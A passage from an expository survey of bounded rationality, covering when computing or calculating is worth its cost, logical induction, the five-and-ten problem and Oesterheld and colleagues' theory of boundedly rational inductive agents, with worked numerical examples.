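Now suppose her computation gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever answer is true, and she obeys it blindly. If the digit is not 1, she gets $200 with probability 1 − e and $100 otherwise, an average of 200 − 100e. If the digit is 1, she gets $100 with probability 1 − e and nothing otherwise, an average of 100 − 100e. Before costs, computing is therefore worth

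0.9 × (200 − 100e) + 0.1 × (100 − 100e) = 190 − 100e dollars.

At an error rate of 10%, this equals the $180 she could have had without computing. Above that rate, computing makes her worse off even if it costs nothing.

An agent who knows her error rate would avoid this harm. At e = 0.2, the computation correctly gives a 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and wrongly gives a 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So when the result is 1, the probability that the digit is 1 is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. The box is still worth about $138, so she takes it. A result of 1 should change her mind only if 0.1 × (1 − e) is greater than 0.9 × e, which requires an error rate below 10%.

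| Error rate | Value if she obeys the result | Value if she knows the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 | $190 |
| 5% | $185 | $185 |
| 10% | $180 | $180 |
| 20% | $170 | $180 |
| 30% | $160 | $180 |

At an error rate of 20% or 30% she ignores the result, so she loses only what the computation costs. Overconfidence can lose her more. If her error rate is 20% but she believes it is 2%, she values computing at $188 and will pay up to $8 for it. If it costs $6, she expects to end up with $182 but gets $164 on average, $16 less than if she had taken the box.

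The same computation can be useless to one person and useful to another. The more cautious agent from the first discussion of the box had utilities of 0, 95 and 100 for $0, $100 and $200, so without computing she takes the $100. For her, computing and obeying the result has an expected utility of 99.5 − 14e, which is more than 95 at any error rate e below about 32%. Even a computation that goes wrong one time in five helps her, because if the result is that the digit is not 1, the box is 97% likely to hold $200, and she does better to take it.

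### When to stop computing

*Selecting Computations* (2014) treats a sequence of computations as a decision problem. The agent repeatedly chooses between computing further and stopping to act, and each computation subtracts from its utility. Any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy stops with probability 1. Because finding the best policy may also take a lot of computing, Russell and Wefald suggested assuming that at most one more computation is possible and performing it only if its expected benefit exceeds the utility it subtracts. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever an agent would compute under this one-step rule, it would also compute under the best policy.

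The reverse does not hold, and the one-step rule can make an agent stop too early. At an error rate of 20%, computing the digit once is worthless to the agent who values every dollar equally. But suppose she can compute it twice, with independent errors. The probability that both attempts give a 1 is 0.1, and if they do, the digit is 1 with probability 0.64. The box is then worth $72, so she gains $28 by taking the $100 instead. Before costs, the two attempts are together worth 0.1 × $28 = $2.80. She needs the second attempt only if the first gives a 1, so she makes 1.26 attempts on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if an attempt costs less than about $2.22, but if she followed the one-step rule, she would not make even the first attempt.

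Watson's thinking about Moriarty's bet has the same structure, because only the last step changed his credence. Elga and Rayo treat each step as a decision about what to attend to next.

### Schwarz's puzzle

The agent learns something about the box when she computes the digit, but when she calculates an expected utility, she learns only what her own credences and utilities imply. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz argues that decision theory seems to forbid such calculations if doing them has any disutility.

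Take the person who is wondering whether to bring an umbrella. Bringing it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. Give her a third option, Calculate, which is to work out both figures and then do whatever has the higher one. Suppose the work costs 0.5 units of utility. Calculate ends with her either bringing the umbrella or leaving it, and she could have done either at once and saved the 0.5. If p is the probability that the calculation favours bringing it,

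EU(Calculate) = p × (5 − 0.5) + (1 − p) × (4 − 0.5).

With p = 0.7, this comes to 4.2. A weighted average of 4.5 and 3.5 is less than 5 for any p, so Calculate is never her best option. The same argument works for any credences and utilities.

It assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of whether it rains. The corresponding assumption fails for the box, because the digit she computes determines what is in it. Schwarz thinks such an assumption very rarely fails when she is calculating expected utilities, since the result depends only on her own credences and utilities.

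Schwarz considers the response that Calculate is a process for reaching a decision, so it should be compared with other processes, such as trusting one's instincts, rather than with bringing the umbrella. Calculating could then easily be the best process when the stakes are high. But this response assumes that nobody can act without first choosing a process. If so, the reasoner would also need a process for choosing the process, and so on forever. If she can stop somewhere in this series, it is unclear why she could not skip it and just pick up the umbrella. At a fork in the road, going left, going right and sitting down to calculate all seem to be genuine options. Schwarz is not convinced by this response, though he allows that someone might rescue it.

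His other response is that the puzzle is a case of the problem of logical omniscience. If the agent knows her credences and utilities, what she should do follows from things she knows. A perfect Bayesian agent never calculates anything, because she is coherent and so already certain of whatever follows from what she knows. Spending resources to work out what she should do would therefore be a waste.

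An agent who is not logically omniscient can have a reason to calculate. Suppose she knows that leaving her umbrella has an expected utility of 4, but has not worked out the expected utility of bringing it, 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5. She thinks the sum is equally likely to be 5 or 3, so bringing the umbrella also seems worth 4. If she calculates first, she expects to bring it for 5 half the time and leave it for 4 the other half, an average of 4.5. Calculating is therefore worthwhile if the effort lowers her utility by less than 0.5. This reasoning requires her to give credence to an impossible state, one in which the sum is 3.

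Schwarz points out a further difficulty. If an agent does not know her own credences and utilities, it is unclear how a calculation that uses them could help her. If she does know them, she must be incoherent, and it is no longer obvious that maximising expected utility is the right standard for her. He concludes that we need a good model of such agents before we can say when they should calculate.

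The second half of this dilemma is more serious. Expected utility as executed partly answers it, because it does not require the reasoner to be coherent. An observer can record how well she does when she calculates and when she follows her instincts, allow for the time and effort each takes, and say which serves her better. This does not explain how she could work that out for herself, but she can learn from the same record.

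### Deciding how to decide

The regress in Schwarz's discussion is also a problem for any theory in which agents weigh the cost of thinking. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) points out that economists often assume an agent chooses acts imperfectly because finding the best act is costly, but still chooses the best *procedure* for finding one, even though finding that procedure may be costly too. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a sum that depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. The box raises the same series of problems.

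| Level | Options the agent has | What she may be unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | take the $100 or the box | the digit |
| 1 | also: compute the digit first | how long this will take and how often it goes wrong |
| 2 | also: time herself on a few digits, or look for a better method | whether this preparation is worth the trouble |

Thinking about whether to think can be worthwhile. Suppose she is sure to compute the digit correctly, but the effort is equally likely to cost her $4 or $20. The average cost is $12 and the gain is only $10, so she should not compute. Suppose, however, that she can pay $1 to find out which it is. Half the time she will learn that the cost is $4 and compute the digit, for a net gain of $6. Her average gain is therefore $3, or $2 after paying the $1, compared with taking the box at once. She may also be unsure whether the $1 is well spent, and she could think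 about that too.

Lipman's solution is to distinguish the agent from the theorist who describes her. The theorist adds levels until the description covers everything the agent is unsure about and all her options, including every way of thinking about those options. The only sensible assumption is then that she chooses what seems best to her. The agent does not have to go through the levels herself.

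Lipman shows that such a complete description exists, although levels 0, 1, 2 and so on may not be enough to provide it, even all together. An agent could follow a procedure that starts with a computation from the lowest level, continues with one that first becomes available a level higher, and goes on this way without end. Each step belongs to some finite level, but no finite level contains the whole procedure. So Lipman treats the entire infinite series as a new starting point and adds more levels on top, using infinite numbers to count them. He proves that at some point further levels add nothing new. The description has then reached a *fixed point*, at which it covers all the agent's options and all her uncertainty about them.

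His proof needs a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty one computation can use. Without a limit, she could test whether the true state belonged to any given set of states. There are always more sets than states (three states form eight sets), so the new computations would outnumber the states in any list meant to describe her uncertainty about them. The limit can be very large, even infinite. The ordinary infinite series is enough if every computation has only finitely many possible results, there is a maximum number of steps, and the limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty one computation can use is finite. Lipman thinks a maximum number of steps is often artificial, since there is usually time for one more, but any actual person seems to have one.

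The result defends economists against the charge that they are inconsistent when they assume that limited agents choose optimally among procedures. It gives the agent herself little help, since Lipman stresses that it establishes that a suitable description exists without showing how to construct one, and that it takes her view of her options as given. Someone who spends a week on a $10 question because she greatly overestimates the value of thinking is choosing optimally in Lipman's sense if that seems best to her. He also notes that no procedure can remove the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so she never resolves all her uncertainty.

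### Stopping the regress in practice

A person can stop the regress by estimating the most she could gain from further thought. In the example with the unknown cost, paying $1 to learn the cost raised the agent's expected result from $180 to $182. If she could learn the cost for nothing, it would be $183. So thinking about how best to discover the cost can gain her at most another $1, and she can reasonably stop there. But an agent who has no idea how much is at stake cannot set such a limit.

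She can also act without deliberating about how to decide. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz stresses that decision theory specifies which acts agents should choose, but not how they should arrive at them. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each note would ruin the performance. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop can keep walking unless she learns something surprising. Schwarz suggests that people attach some value to following their habits, plans or orders, which lets them maximise expected utility with little effort. This explains well how people manage with so little calculation, but it is a weak defence of any particular habit, because a soldier who cares enough about obedience maximises his expected utility by obeying even a foolish order.

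Another solution is to have someone other than the reasoner do the optimising. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, looks for the best way to assign degrees of belief to unproved mathematical statements with limited computing power. He assumes that the analyst who compares the methods has no such limits. He acknowledges that this assumption is false but says it avoids a regress. Computer scientists can make the same assumption when they look for the best program for a given machine, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

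This approach requires considering a whole class of questions together. As MacFie points out, the best answer to a single mathematical question is trivially the true one, so the best method for that question is to print the answer without any work. For the box, that method would be "take the box". A method's score reflects good reasoning only if the method has to handle many digits.

### Choosing an algorithm

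Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, build the cost of thinking into the decision problem. Their agent chooses an algorithm, in the form of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer program), and the algorithm chooses the act. It receives an input t, such as a number to test. The state s settles what algorithm M will output, written O(M, s, t), and how much running it will cost, written C(M, s, t). The expected utility of choosing M is

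EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs. The cost can reflect running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.

In one of their examples, the agent has to say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and saying "pass" is worth 1. She loses 10 if her algorithm takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million). Let a wrong answer be worth −10, as in the informal version of the example, and suppose that half the numbers she receives are prime. She knows a thorough test that is always right but has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time, and a quick test that always finishes in time but is right 90% of the time.

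| Algorithm | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Say "not prime" at once | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 | 0 |
| Pass at once | 1 | 1 |
| Thorough test, however long it takes | 10 − 1/3 × 10 | 6.67 |
| Thorough test, but pass at the deadline | 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 | 7 |
| Quick test | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 | 8 |

The reasoner should use the quick test, although it makes mistakes and the thorough one does not. If the quick test's accuracy fell below 85%, she should switch to the thorough test and pass at the deadline.

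The best choice also depends on which numbers she expects. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if they were all equally likely, saying "not prime" without looking would be worth about 9.25, more than anything in the table.

Halpern and colleagues notice that a version of Schwarz's puzzle arises here. If the agent chooses an algorithm after seeing the number, the best one just prints the right answer, but she cannot pick it out because she does not know whether the number is prime. They represent her ignorance with impossible states, in which a composite number is prime or an algorithm halts in fewer steps than it really needs. Her credences in these states give the probabilities in the table. Because the probabilities are her credences, the model yields only an estimate of expected utility. If the quick test is really right only 80% of the time, its actual expected utility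 is 6, and she would have done better to use the thorough one.

In a comment under his post, Schwarz groups their approach with the response that compares processes, and suspects that the credences in impossible states need more attention. That seems right. She can get a clear answer from the model once she has probabilities for running times and errors, but the model does not cover how she should arrive at them or how much time and effort it takes her to compare the algorithms.

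Even so, the model accounts for some behaviour that looks irrational. In a second example, an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. She can first read a series of reports, each with a 70% chance of being correct. A correct guess is worth 1, and the effort of reading each report reduces her payoff by 0.04. Her best policy is to read until one answer is two reports ahead, which makes her guess right about 84% of the time. She ignores everything after that, so early reports influence her more than later ones.

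Two people who follow this policy can receive the same new reports and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Ann has already seen one report of 0 and Bob has seen one report of 1, and both then receive the reports 0, 1, 1. After the first of these, Ann has two reports of 0 and stops reading. Bob reads all three and has three reports of 1 and one of 0. Ann concludes that the bit is 0 and Bob concludes that it is 1, although each has followed the best policy given the cost of reading. This shows that reading costs could produce polarised beliefs, but not that they are the usual cause.

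Accounting for the time and effort that computation takes also explains why people pay for information that tells them nothing about the outcome they care about. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret number in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's credences about the secret, so on the standard account it has no value. But it cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one try per second, trying them all would take about 12 days instead of about 35,000 years.

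### When a logical fact is worth learning

Pettigrew uses the value of reasoning to determine when logical ignorance is irrational. Building on Hacking's idea of personal possibility, he counts a world as possible for an agent until she rules it out by observation or thought. Proving a theorem is then like looking out of the window, since both rule out some of these worlds.

This lets Pettigrew apply a theorem about evidence that Good published in 1967, as Hacking had suggested in the same year. Divide the agent's possible worlds into groups E₁, E₂, … , so that exactly one group contains the actual world, and suppose she can find out which one before she acts. Let c be her present credences, a the option that is best by those credences, and aᵢ the option that will be best once she has learned Eᵢ. The theorem is that

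Σᵢ Σ c(w) · u(aᵢ, w) ≥ Σ c(w) · u(a, w),

where the inner sum on the left covers the worlds w in Eᵢ, and the sum on the right covers all her possible worlds. In words, she expects to do at least as well if she learns first. The reason is that a is still available after she has learned Eᵢ, so she will switch to another option only if her new credences favour it. She expects to do strictly better if some result that she thinks possible would change which options are best. With the box, the left side is $190 and the right side is $180.

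The theorem applies only if the learning is free and what she learns correctly identifies the group that contains the actual world. She must also update by conditionalising on that group and then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The agent who fully trusted a computation with a 20% error rate lost $10 because she broke the rule about updating. She updated as if she had learned that the digit was 1, when she had learned only that her computation gave 1. If she conditionalises on what she really learned, she keeps the box and loses nothing. With more serious errors, the theorem may not apply at all. If a slip in a proof leads her to rule out the actual world, nothing guarantees that she will choose better than before.

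Reasoning always has a cost for real people, so Pettigrew compares that cost with the expected gain. An agent is open to criticism if she skips reasoning whose expected gain exceeds its cost. This gives plausible verdicts. A logic teacher who is unsure of a law he has derived a hundred times could check it with almost no effort, while a first-year student would have to work much harder. The teacher's doubt can therefore be irrational when the student's is not.

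The account also gives a reason to expect an ideal agent to be logically omniscient without expecting her to know every fact. If thinking takes her no time or effort, she has no excuse for leaving any logical question open. Observation can still take time and effort, so she may reasonably not know the weather on the other side of the world.

An agent's credences often don't settle how likely she finds each individual world. There are then several ways to fill in the missing probabilities, and reasoning may be worth its cost on some of them but not on others. Pettigrew says she is required to reason only if it is worth its cost on all of them. Someone with few definite opinions will seldom violate this lenient standard.

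Overconfident people can also escape criticism. An agent who is certain that 91 is prime gives no credence to the result that would change her bets, so she sees no reason to spend even a few seconds dividing 91 by 7. Yet doing so would keep her from selling the pair of tickets that loses 25 cents. Pettigrew leaves open what it takes to rule out a world, but he mentions the possibility that only a reliable way of thinking can do it. On that reading, if she reached her belief carelessly, she has not ruled out that 91 is divisible by 7 and should not be certain that it is prime. Whether she ought to check then depends on how reliable her thinking is, which she may be unable to judge.

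## Rationality judged over a long sequence of choices

An agent who cannot judge how reliable her reasoning is can still track how well it has worked. If she is certain of one false claim after another and bets on each, she can tell from her losses that something is wrong, even if she never finds the mistake. Under some theories of rationality, she can therefore be wrong on any particular occasion, and her rationality depends on whether someone with limited computing power could outdo her forever, either by winning ever more money from her or by offering better advice that she keeps ignoring.

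### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to credences in mathematical statements. Each day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence works like the $1 tickets in a Dutch book, so her price for the sentence is her credence in it. A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences that the process has not yet reached.

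Her opponents are *traders*, which are rules that determine what to buy and sell each day from the prices so far. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Limiting her opponents to such traders makes the standard achievable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only an omniscient agent is safe from every classical Dutch book.

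To define success for a trader, take every way of labelling the sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by day n. Each labelling gives the trader's cash and shares on day n a value. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these values, for all days and all such labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and has no limit on what it can gain. The *logical induction criterion* is then:

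A sequence of prices satisfies the criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

A reasoner whose prices satisfy the logical induction criterion is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has by then risked $4.50 on nine shares. From that day every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and the gain keeps growing without limit. These prices therefore fail the criterion.

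A trader can also exploit prices for sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Let A and B be two such sentences, and suppose arithmetic can prove "A or B". A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents pays $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining labelling of sentences as true or false, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase every day.

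### Patterns that outrun proofs

Several properties of good reasoning follow from this criterion. The price of each sentence converges to a limit, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These limits obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns to recognise theorems long before the deductive process proves them. If a simple program can list a sequence of theorems, from some point on she will be nearly certain of the nth theorem by day n, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust the later ones without waiting for proofs.

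The best-known result concerns sentences in which she finds no such pattern, such as "the nth digit of pi is 7" for large n. If her prices for these sentences stay near 15 cents, a trader can sell her one share in each, taking in 15 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. If her prices stay near 5 cents, the trader can profit by buying instead. She avoids exploitation only if her prices approach 10 cents. When she later has the resources to compute a digit, her credence in the sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

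The theorem covers digits so remote that she cannot compute the nth one on the list by day n. It also assumes that the digits are *pseudorandom* for her, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses her prices, can pick out an endless series of them in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This is plausible for pi but unproven. Savage's theory required her to be certain about a remote digit. A logical inductor gives the answer that seems sensible to everybody, about one in ten, because any other answer would eventually make her lose an unlimited amount of money.

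A long record can still make good credences look bad. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each group has its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should have credence 0.5 in each sentence. But if the first three groups turn out false and the fourth true, 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90%. If the fifth group is false, the share drops to 9%. For sequences like this, Garrabrant and colleagues can show only that the average error of her credences keeps returning to near zero, unless she learns how earlier sentences turned out before she assigns credences to later ones.

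The guarantees also set no deadline for correcting mistakes. A trader who gains 50 cents a day for a million days does not count as exploiting the market if the reasoner then corrects her price, because the trader's gains stop at $500,000. The reasoner could likewise be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be very slow and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also does not choose acts or decide which sentences are worth thinking about.

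### The five-and-ten problem

Adding choice to such a theory is difficult when the agent has credences about what she herself will do. She then can't simply use her credences about what will happen if she performs each act to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world she reasons about. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she is certain that she will take the $5, her credence that she takes the $10 is 0. To find her credence that she gets $10 *given* that she takes the $10, she has to divide 0 by 0.

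A program that chooses by searching for proofs can get stuck or, worse, choose the smaller payoff. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and knows that it will receive the value of the bill it takes, either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

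Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
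4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The claim that the $10 would yield nothing is true, but only because the program acts on it. More thought doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no mistake. A program that ran out of time before finding the proof would take the $10, so greater logical competence makes the result worse here.

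The program needs a sensible answer to what would happen if it took the $10, even though its code makes that logically impossible. In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its *antecedent*, the "if" part, is impossible. So "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the program takes the $10, it gets $10" are both theorems.

People seldom get into this position. In a LessWrong discussion of the problem, Demski describes someone who knows she will take the $10 and has absurd ideas about what taking the $5 would involve, such as that she would have to be blind. These ideas are harmless because she is taking the better bill anyway. They would be harmful if she were taking the $5 and they were about the $10. People do make milder versions of this mistake that involve no logical impossibility. An employee who is sure that asking for a pay rise would get her fired never asks, so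 she never finds out that she is wrong.

Logical inductors have the same weakness. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent who gets her expectations about each bill from bets that are void if she does not take it. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and bets that the $10 would yield nothing. The agent takes the $5, which voids the bets on the $10, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round. No other trader is rich enough to correct the price. The agent therefore takes the $5 every time, even though her credences satisfy the criterion.

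For some problems, omniscience about one's own choice is contradictory. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent were going to take the sure 1/2, she would know that the other option paid more, and if she were going to take the other option, she would know that it paid nothing. Either way, she would have reason to switch, so no deterministic agent can both foresee her choice correctly and choose what then looks best.

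### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally. Under *epsilon exploration*, she takes each option with some small probability ε, whatever she expects from it. This works in the five-and-ten problem because she sometimes takes the $10, so the bets on it are no longer always void, and the trader who bet that it yields nothing loses money. She learns to take the $10 except when she is exploring.

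For programs that search for proofs, the counterpart is the *chicken rule*. If the program proves that it will take an act, it does something else. A consistent system then cannot prove in advance what the program will do, which blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. In the LessWrong discussion, Garrabrant notes that this works smoothly only for a system that draws every consequence of what it has proved. A less thorough system might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The rule would not apply to the longer sentence, so the argument from Löb's theorem could still go through.

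Exploration can be dangerous when a choice is irreversible. If a program can shut itself down, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploring that option at each decision, the chance that it will still be running after a thousand decisions is only 37%.

Another drawback, which Garrabrant considers more serious, is that exploring an act can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent takes the $5 or the $10 as before, but a predictor also pays her $100 times its credence that she will take the $5. If that credence is q, she gets 5 + 100q dollars with the $5 bill and 10 + 100q with the $10 bill. The predictor cannot tell when she will explore, so q is the same whichever bill she tries. The $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and she learns to take it. As the predictor learns this too, q falls towards 0, and she ends up with little more than $10 a round, whereas an agent who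 almost always took the $5 would get about $105.

Decision theorists would disagree about whether that agent is more rational, because the example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which they have long disputed. Some would say that the $10 is the right choice because it adds $5 whatever the predictor predicted. But exploration settles the question without giving an argument for the answer, since the agent only learns what happens when she acts unpredictably.

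### Advisers and their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) try to avoid claims about acts the agent does not perform. In each round t, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. She states an estimate eₜ of the reward before receiving it. The theory does not define the rewards that the other options would have given. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round, even if her choice affects later rounds.

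Oesterheld and colleagues compare the reasoner with a list of *hypotheses*, which are like advisers. In each round, an adviser recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The list might include every adviser whose advice a computer could compute within a certain time. She has to meet two conditions.

*No overestimation.* Her average overestimate in the first T rounds is

(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over t = 1, … , T.

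As T grows, this must not stay above any positive number, however small, or keep returning above it.

*Coverage.* She *rejects* an adviser in round t if his promise is higher than her estimate, hₜ > eₜ. If she rejects him infinitely often, she must have tested him. A *test set* M contains only rounds in which she took the option he recommended, and his *record* on it up to round T is

Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds t in M up to T.

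The record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which she rejects him.

An agent who meets both conditions is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. Each condition is easy to meet alone. If she always estimates 0, she never overestimates, and if she always estimates 1, she has no adviser to reject. To meet both, she has to earn what the trustworthy advisers promise.

Suppose an agent who gets three products in ten wrong faces the multiplication bet every day with new numbers. If we rescale the money so that losing £200 is a reward of 0 and winning £100 is a reward of 1, the sure £40 is worth 0.8 and betting gives her 0.7 on average. If she thinks her error rate is 0.1 and always bets, she estimates 0.9 and overestimates by 0.2 a day, which the first condition forbids. If she lowers her estimate to 0.7 and keeps betting, an adviser who recommends the £40 and promises 0.8 outbids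 her estimate every day, and his record never falls because he always keeps his promise. She can satisfy both conditions only by taking the £40 on nearly all days. In effect, the theory requires her to bring her estimated expected utility into line with her expected utility as executed.

The promises are essential because without them she might follow whichever adviser had earned the highest average reward, and an unlucky pattern of tests could mislead her. For example, her options might be numbers, with her reward being the number she picks. One adviser always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one. If she tests the first on the choice between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second on the choice between 0.6 and 0.9, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse adviser looks better. With promises, the first adviser offers 0.9 whenever the options are 0.6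 and 0.9. If she keeps taking 0.6, she is rejecting a higher offer from an adviser who has never broken a promise.

### A run of the auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the advisers in every round. Each adviser starts with an empty account and bids the reward he promises or his whole balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts his bid as her estimate. He pays the bid and receives the reward. After each round every adviser also receives an allowance, for instance 1/(n·i²) for the ith adviser in round n. These allowances shrink, so the average total paid out per round tends to zero, but each adviser's allowances still add up without limit.

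Suppose the agent can take either a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. She cannot predict these digits. The cautious adviser, first on the list, recommends the sure 0.6 and promises 0.6. The bold adviser, second on the list, recommends the bet and promises 0.9. The table shows one possible run, in which the first three digits she bets on are 1, 0 and 0.

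| Round | Cautious bid | Bold bid | She takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the sure 0.6 (after a tie) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | the sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | the sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | the digit | 1 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | the digit | 0 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.17 | the sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 49 | 0.600 | 0.602 | the digit | 0 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | the sure 0.6 | 0.6 |

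The bold adviser needs six rounds of allowances before he can outbid his rival. His success in round 7 lets him bid the full 0.9 in round 8, and he loses it. He then has to save until round 49, and after losing again he gets no chance until round 536. His record after three tests is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.7. If half the digits are 1s, his record will fall by 0.4 per test on average and go to minus infinity, which justifies rejecting him. The tests never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

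No agent can meet the standard for advisers who can compute as much as she can. Suppose an adviser can predict her choice. Whenever she has at least two options and her estimate is below 1, he recommends an option she won't choose and promises 1. She keeps rejecting him and never tests him. The agent therefore has to be able to compute slightly more than any adviser on her list, and her rationality is always relative to that list.

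### What the agent learns to expect

If every round includes an option that guarantees some reward, and the agent can identify it quickly, her average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. In particular, nobody can keep extracting money from her if she is free to decline.

A similar result holds for lotteries. If each round offers a lottery whose expected payoff she can easily calculate, then with probability 1 her average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those expected payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for options that are fully determined but pseudo-random, such as remote digits of pi, as long as neither she nor her advisers can efficiently pick out rounds in which the average payoff differs from that of a truly random draw.

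Suppose the sure reward in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.6, and an adviser recommends the digit and promises 0.49. He earns 0.5 per test on average, so his record rises and she can reject him only finitely often. Her estimates must eventually be at least 0.49, and she has to earn that much to avoid overestimating. If she takes the digit in a fraction q of the rounds, she earns 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q), which reaches 0.49 only if q is at least 0.9. Advisers who promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push q towards 1. She ends up choosing as if she had credence 0.5 in each digit, although the theory doesn't assign her any credences.

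The same reasoning solves the five-and-ten problem. If an adviser recommends the $10 and promises $10, his promise comes true every time she follows him. She can reject him only finitely often, so in the limit she has to earn $10 a round, which she can do only by taking the $10 in nearly every round. Nobody has to evaluate the conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0". Advisers can make promises only about the option they recommend, so a pessimistic claim about the $10 cannot count against it. When she chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if she declines it, she learns to take the 1/2, because the other option pays nothing whenever she takes it.

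Tests are still a form of exploration and share some of its dangers. If the reasoner keeps rejecting an adviser who recommends an irreversible act and promises a reward of 1, the theory requires her to test his advice, and a single test may lose her all later rewards. That loss does not count against the act, because under the theory she aims only at the reward of the current round. The theory's advantage is that she judges each act by what happened when she really chose it, and she does not have to choose at random.

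Oesterheld and colleagues also reject *regret*, a common standard in the study of learning, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. In their example, which has two options and a predictor, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more.

| She always takes | Reward | Regret |
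|---|---|---|
| the first option | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| the second option | 0.25 | 0 |

To minimise regret, she would have to choose the lowest possible reward. By this standard, it is better to make the options she does not take worthless than to earn more. People who favour taking the $10 in Newcomb's problem may not be convinced, but the case is at least a strong reason not to treat low regret as an obvious requirement of rationality.

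### Two such agents in a game

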